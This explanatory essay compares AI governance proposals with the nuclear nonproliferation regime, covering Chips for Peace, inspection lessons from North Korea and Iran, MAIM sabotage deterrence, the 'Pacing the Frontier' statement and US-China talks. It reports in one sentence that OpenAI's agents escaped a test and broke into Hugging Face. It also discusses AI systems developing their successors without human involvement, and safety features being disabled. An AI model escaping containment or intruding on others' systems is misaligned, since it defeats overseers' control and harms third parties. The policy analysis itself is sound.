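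Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the agreement partly by arguing that Saudi Arabia might otherwise buy from China or Russia. If he is right, the United States could not have insisted on the terms it got from the Emirates. An American government that offered chips in return for restraint would have a stronger position today, because no other country makes chips as good. That advantage would gradually shrink as Huawei's chips improved.

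### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) adapts the nuclear bargain to AI. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group open to most countries willing to make three commitments.

Each member would regulate its most advanced AI at home, to safety standards that the members had agreed on. The standards would cover only large-scale dangers, and models without dangerous abilities would stay under ordinary national law. Members that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. The poorer members could choose subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, chips reserved for running them, training for local staff, or cash. All members would also cooperate to keep dangerous AI from non-members by guarding model weights, controlling chip exports and perhaps building locks into the chips.

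The commitments are meant to support one another. Shared benefits compensate members for the burden of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting members with unregulated AI. O'Keefe writes that the power to withhold chips "undergirds the whole agreement", much as control over HEU does in nuclear energy.

A central organisation would set the standards, and national governments would apply them. The organisation's experts could inspect members, and members would also assess one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its supply of chips and models.

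O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country collect chips and model weights as benefits, then leave and keep them. India did something similar with its Canadian reactor. Expulsion would be a weak penalty, because the chips would keep working for years and nobody could take back a copied model. O'Keefe also points out that some people in poorer countries feel the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology have not delivered what they promised. Their governments might therefore ask for larger and earlier benefits from an AI scheme.

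### Whether access would buy restraint

Most countries could easily promise not to build superintelligence, since they could not build it anyway. They want access to AI. Chatham House finds that many governments in the Global South care more about getting AI infrastructure and computing power than about writing their own rules. Offering access would therefore be a good way to get them to join an agreement, and wide membership would help with inspections and with stopping smugglers. But an agreement with these countries would not restrain the few governments that might train a dangerous model.

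The nuclear exchange had a similar limitation, because several countries that seriously considered the bomb gave it up for reasons that had little to do with cheap reactors. In the mid-1970s South Korea was planning to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have given it plutonium. The United States threatened to withdraw nuclear cooperation and the military protection that South Korea depended on, and the South Korean government cancelled the purchase. Chips could be offered in place of reactors, but nobody has proposed a convincing AI equivalent of the military protection.

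China already has its own developers and chip factories. When American executives travelled to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, China did not respond to the possibility of buying Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Mint's *As America and China swap roles in their great power rivalry*. This suggests that China puts a high value on not depending on American suppliers. It is only weak evidence that China would not accept restraint in exchange for chips, because nobody asked for restraint; the American government wanted 25 per cent of the price, according to CEPA's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China*.

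A rich country could also offer access to a model over the internet instead of chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed this for NPT+, and it solves O'Keefe's problem, since a country that left the group would have no weights or hardware to take with it. But the offer is also less attractive, because the recipient could lose access without having done anything wrong. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of them would have lost it, and its own government would have had no say in the decision.

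Iranian officials have often cited a comparable experience to justify enriching their own uranium. In the 1970s the Shah's government invested in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in return for a share of its output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran never received any of the enriched uranium. Their argument may be partly an excuse, but a supplier that wants to discourage countries from building their own systems has to be more reliable than France was.

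AI is also much easier to get without a treaty than a nuclear reactor is. Anyone can subscribe to a good model or download a free one that is several months behind. A government would accept limits only in return for something better than its citizens can already get, such as the newest models or a large guaranteed supply of computing power. Those are the benefits the leading countries would least want to give away.

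The United States already uses access to build a coalition, though for another purpose. *Pax Silica* is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* says that access is traded for partners' contributions more readily under this approach than under the Biden administration. Members are expected to coordinate their export controls and investment rules. So governments will change their policies to stay close to the leading supplier, but this group does not limit how fast they develop AI.

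### When companies own the technology

Eisenhower could offer nuclear material because the US government owned all the nuclear material in the country. American companies could not own any until 1964. Today private companies own the leading models outside China and most of the chips. To keep a promise of cheap access to these models and chips, the US government would have to pay the companies or compel them. It would also need their cooperation for inspections.

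O'Keefe thinks private ownership could make an agreement easier to keep, because a government may regulate a company more strictly than its own army or intelligence services. He adds that a government might still be lenient with a company it saw as a national champion. Chatham House is more pessimistic and argues that regulators lack the staff, computers and legal powers to check what companies tell them. It compares the largest cloud companies' estimated $527 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to enforce its AI Act.

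Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different stages. Governments can get better at regulating if they spend money on it, and private companies are at least easier to inspect than a military laboratory. But the closer a model came to being a decisive weapon, the more likely a government would be to take over the project. A takeover would make O'Keefe's main assumption false when the agreement mattered most.

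### North Korea leaves

The IAEA cannot punish countries. If its inspectors find a serious violation, its board of 35 governments can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. North Korea was the first hard test of this arrangement.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on one occasion. The IAEA took samples, and their mix of isotopes showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty, which allows members to withdraw on three months' notice.

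The inspectors had finished their part within a year, but acting on their findings took much longer. The Security Council only urged North Korea to reconsider. American officials prepared plans to bomb its reactor but feared a war that could kill huge numbers of people in South Korea. In 1994 the two governments made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, and the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

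The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test. In 2024 Russia, which was by then buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored those sanctions.

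A member of an AI treaty could do the same: join, build up its chips lawfully, refuse an inspection and leave. North Korea's first nuclear test came more than three years after its withdrawal, partly because it had to separate and shape the plutonium. A country with a large data centre could start a forbidden training run on the day it expelled the inspectors and might finish it in a few months. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict the factories and equipment that members could build up before leaving.

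### Iran stays and loses its inspectors

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States left the agreement anyway in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed them. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This stock contained more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of U-235 and needed little further enrichment work to reach weapons grade.

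Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, an Iranian publication of a November 2026 IAEA report, describes much of what followed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds that Iran has broken its safeguards agreement by not explaining undeclared material |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States bombs three of them on 22 June |
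| End of June 2025 | The IAEA withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how inspections could resume |
| 20 November 2025 | The board demands an account of the uranium, and Iran declares the Cairo agreement void |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel start a new air war against Iran |
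| September 2026 | The board refers Iran to the Security Council |

Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هستهایش گزارش دهد»* reports that 19 board members supported the November 2025 resolution, 12 abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. Russia and China can also veto new sanctions in the Security Council.

In late 2026 nobody outside Iran could say with confidence where the 440 kilograms of enriched uranium were. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power station that year. On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency has not accused Iran of using the uranium for a weapon. The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded immediate access. Iran, Russia and China had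 declared a day earlier that full inspections could resume only when the attacks and threats had ended, as Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports.

The bombing did halt enrichment, according to Iran's foreign minister, who said in November 2025 that the attacks had hit the plants where it was done. But inspectors had measured the uranium stock regularly before the attacks, and by November 2026 they had not been able to check it for about 18 months. North Korea left the treaty, built bombs, and has not been attacked, while Iran stayed in the treaty without a bomb and was attacked twice. That contrast gives governments a reason not to accept inspectors.

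### What an inspector's finding can settle

Brundage concludes from Iran's case that an inspectorate can tell governments what is happening, but not what to do about a country that won't follow the rules or a danger that the rules don't cover. Nor did inspection keep the United States in the 2015 agreement, despite a trusted finding that Iran was complying.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and even American and Israeli officials seemed to disagree about that. In AI, tracking the world's ten largest data centres may be feasible, but it would be far harder to notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature because the feature was slowing down automated research.

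Governments might also have much less time to respond to a violation. The 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, which left time for talks or sanctions. Brundage thinks some important changes in an AI project could take hours or even seconds, though nobody knows. If he is right about even a few of them, a treaty that sent every dispute to a council for debate would be useless in those cases. Members would have to agree in advance on automatic responses, such as switching off a data centre until inspectors were satisfied.

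### Threatening to sabotage data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of enforcement that needs no council. They assume that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it. It would spy on the project, then interfere covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre or its power supply. If every government expected this, none would gain by racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think it already exists in a rough form, because data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, and most AI companies have weak security.

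Under the proposal, governments would make this situation safer by telling one another which kinds of project they would disrupt and how they would escalate. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough to be reassured. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a government acts before the dangerous system exists, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack. They compare this to the American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme.

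The main objection to MAIM is that governments can't see enough of each other's AI work to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this difficulty is bigger than MAIM's supporters admit. Satellites can show a new data centre, but not a better algorithm that makes an existing one more powerful. A government that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but acting on a guess may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise concludes that such a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

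Hendrycks and Khoja suggest watching above all for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no people involved. In principle this is clearly different from people doing research with AI's help, but outsiders would find the two hard to tell apart. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 per cent of its code. A foreign intelligence agency would need a source inside the company to know whether people were still directing the work.

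David Abecassis of MIRI objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put it at months to years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be before it used nuclear weapons, and no country has tested that threshold. This is a fair point about attacks on a power grid, which the victim would notice at once, but it is less reassuring about research that a rival may never notice.

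Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also disputes that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone reliably. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the plan assumes a stage of AI progress that rivals can detect in time to interrupt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if companies protected their projects too well for spies and hackers to disrupt. Only missiles would remain, and firing them at a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war.

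Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is largely true, and governments would probably consider sabotage even if no one had written a paper about it. But they also say that the more stable versions of MAIM include verification and enforcement. The threat of sabotage may therefore push governments towards inspections, but it can't replace them. Their Iranian example is also a warning, because the attackers were far stronger than Iran and their strikes ended the inspections that had shown them where the uranium was. After an attack on a Chinese or American data centre, the victim would have a strong reason to hide its next one.

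### Pacing the Frontier

Until 2026 hardly anyone with power over AI was asking for a way to slow it down. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow the automated development of AI, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

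One week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories said that competition prevented any company from slowing down alone.

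The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call for pacing, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it. Amodei's essay on the subject combined pacing with tighter export controls and action against distillation, to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed it as fearmongering.

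Amodei's combination repeats a mistake of the Baruch Plan. The leading country proposes limits for everyone and says openly that it intends to stay ahead. China has even less reason to accept such an offer than the Soviet Union had in 1946, because its models are already close to the American ones and it is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. Export controls may be good policy without an agreement, but as part of an offer to China they would need an end date.

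### What Washington and Beijing have done

Chinese officials distrusted American proposals long before Amodei's essay. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland where the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

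Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round of talks in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). They did not agree on any limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". Xi said that AI should remain under human control but did not offer to slow its development. China had founded its World AI Cooperation Organization in July, and in November the United States extended its chip controls to foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

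Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically impossible for the United States and China at present. In its view, the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights and training methods. It expects serious rules to come only after a crisis. No technical advance would change the American objection, but the verification research of the past two years could eventually weaken the Chinese one, since much of it aims to check a data centre without revealing the model.

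American and Chinese experts are doing some of the groundwork outside government. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) describes their frequent private meetings, where they can discuss sensitive matters without having to reach a public agreement. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, credits years of such meetings with making the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons possible. That agreement was much easier to reach than a limit on AI capability would be, because neither government wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, while both still want more capable AI.
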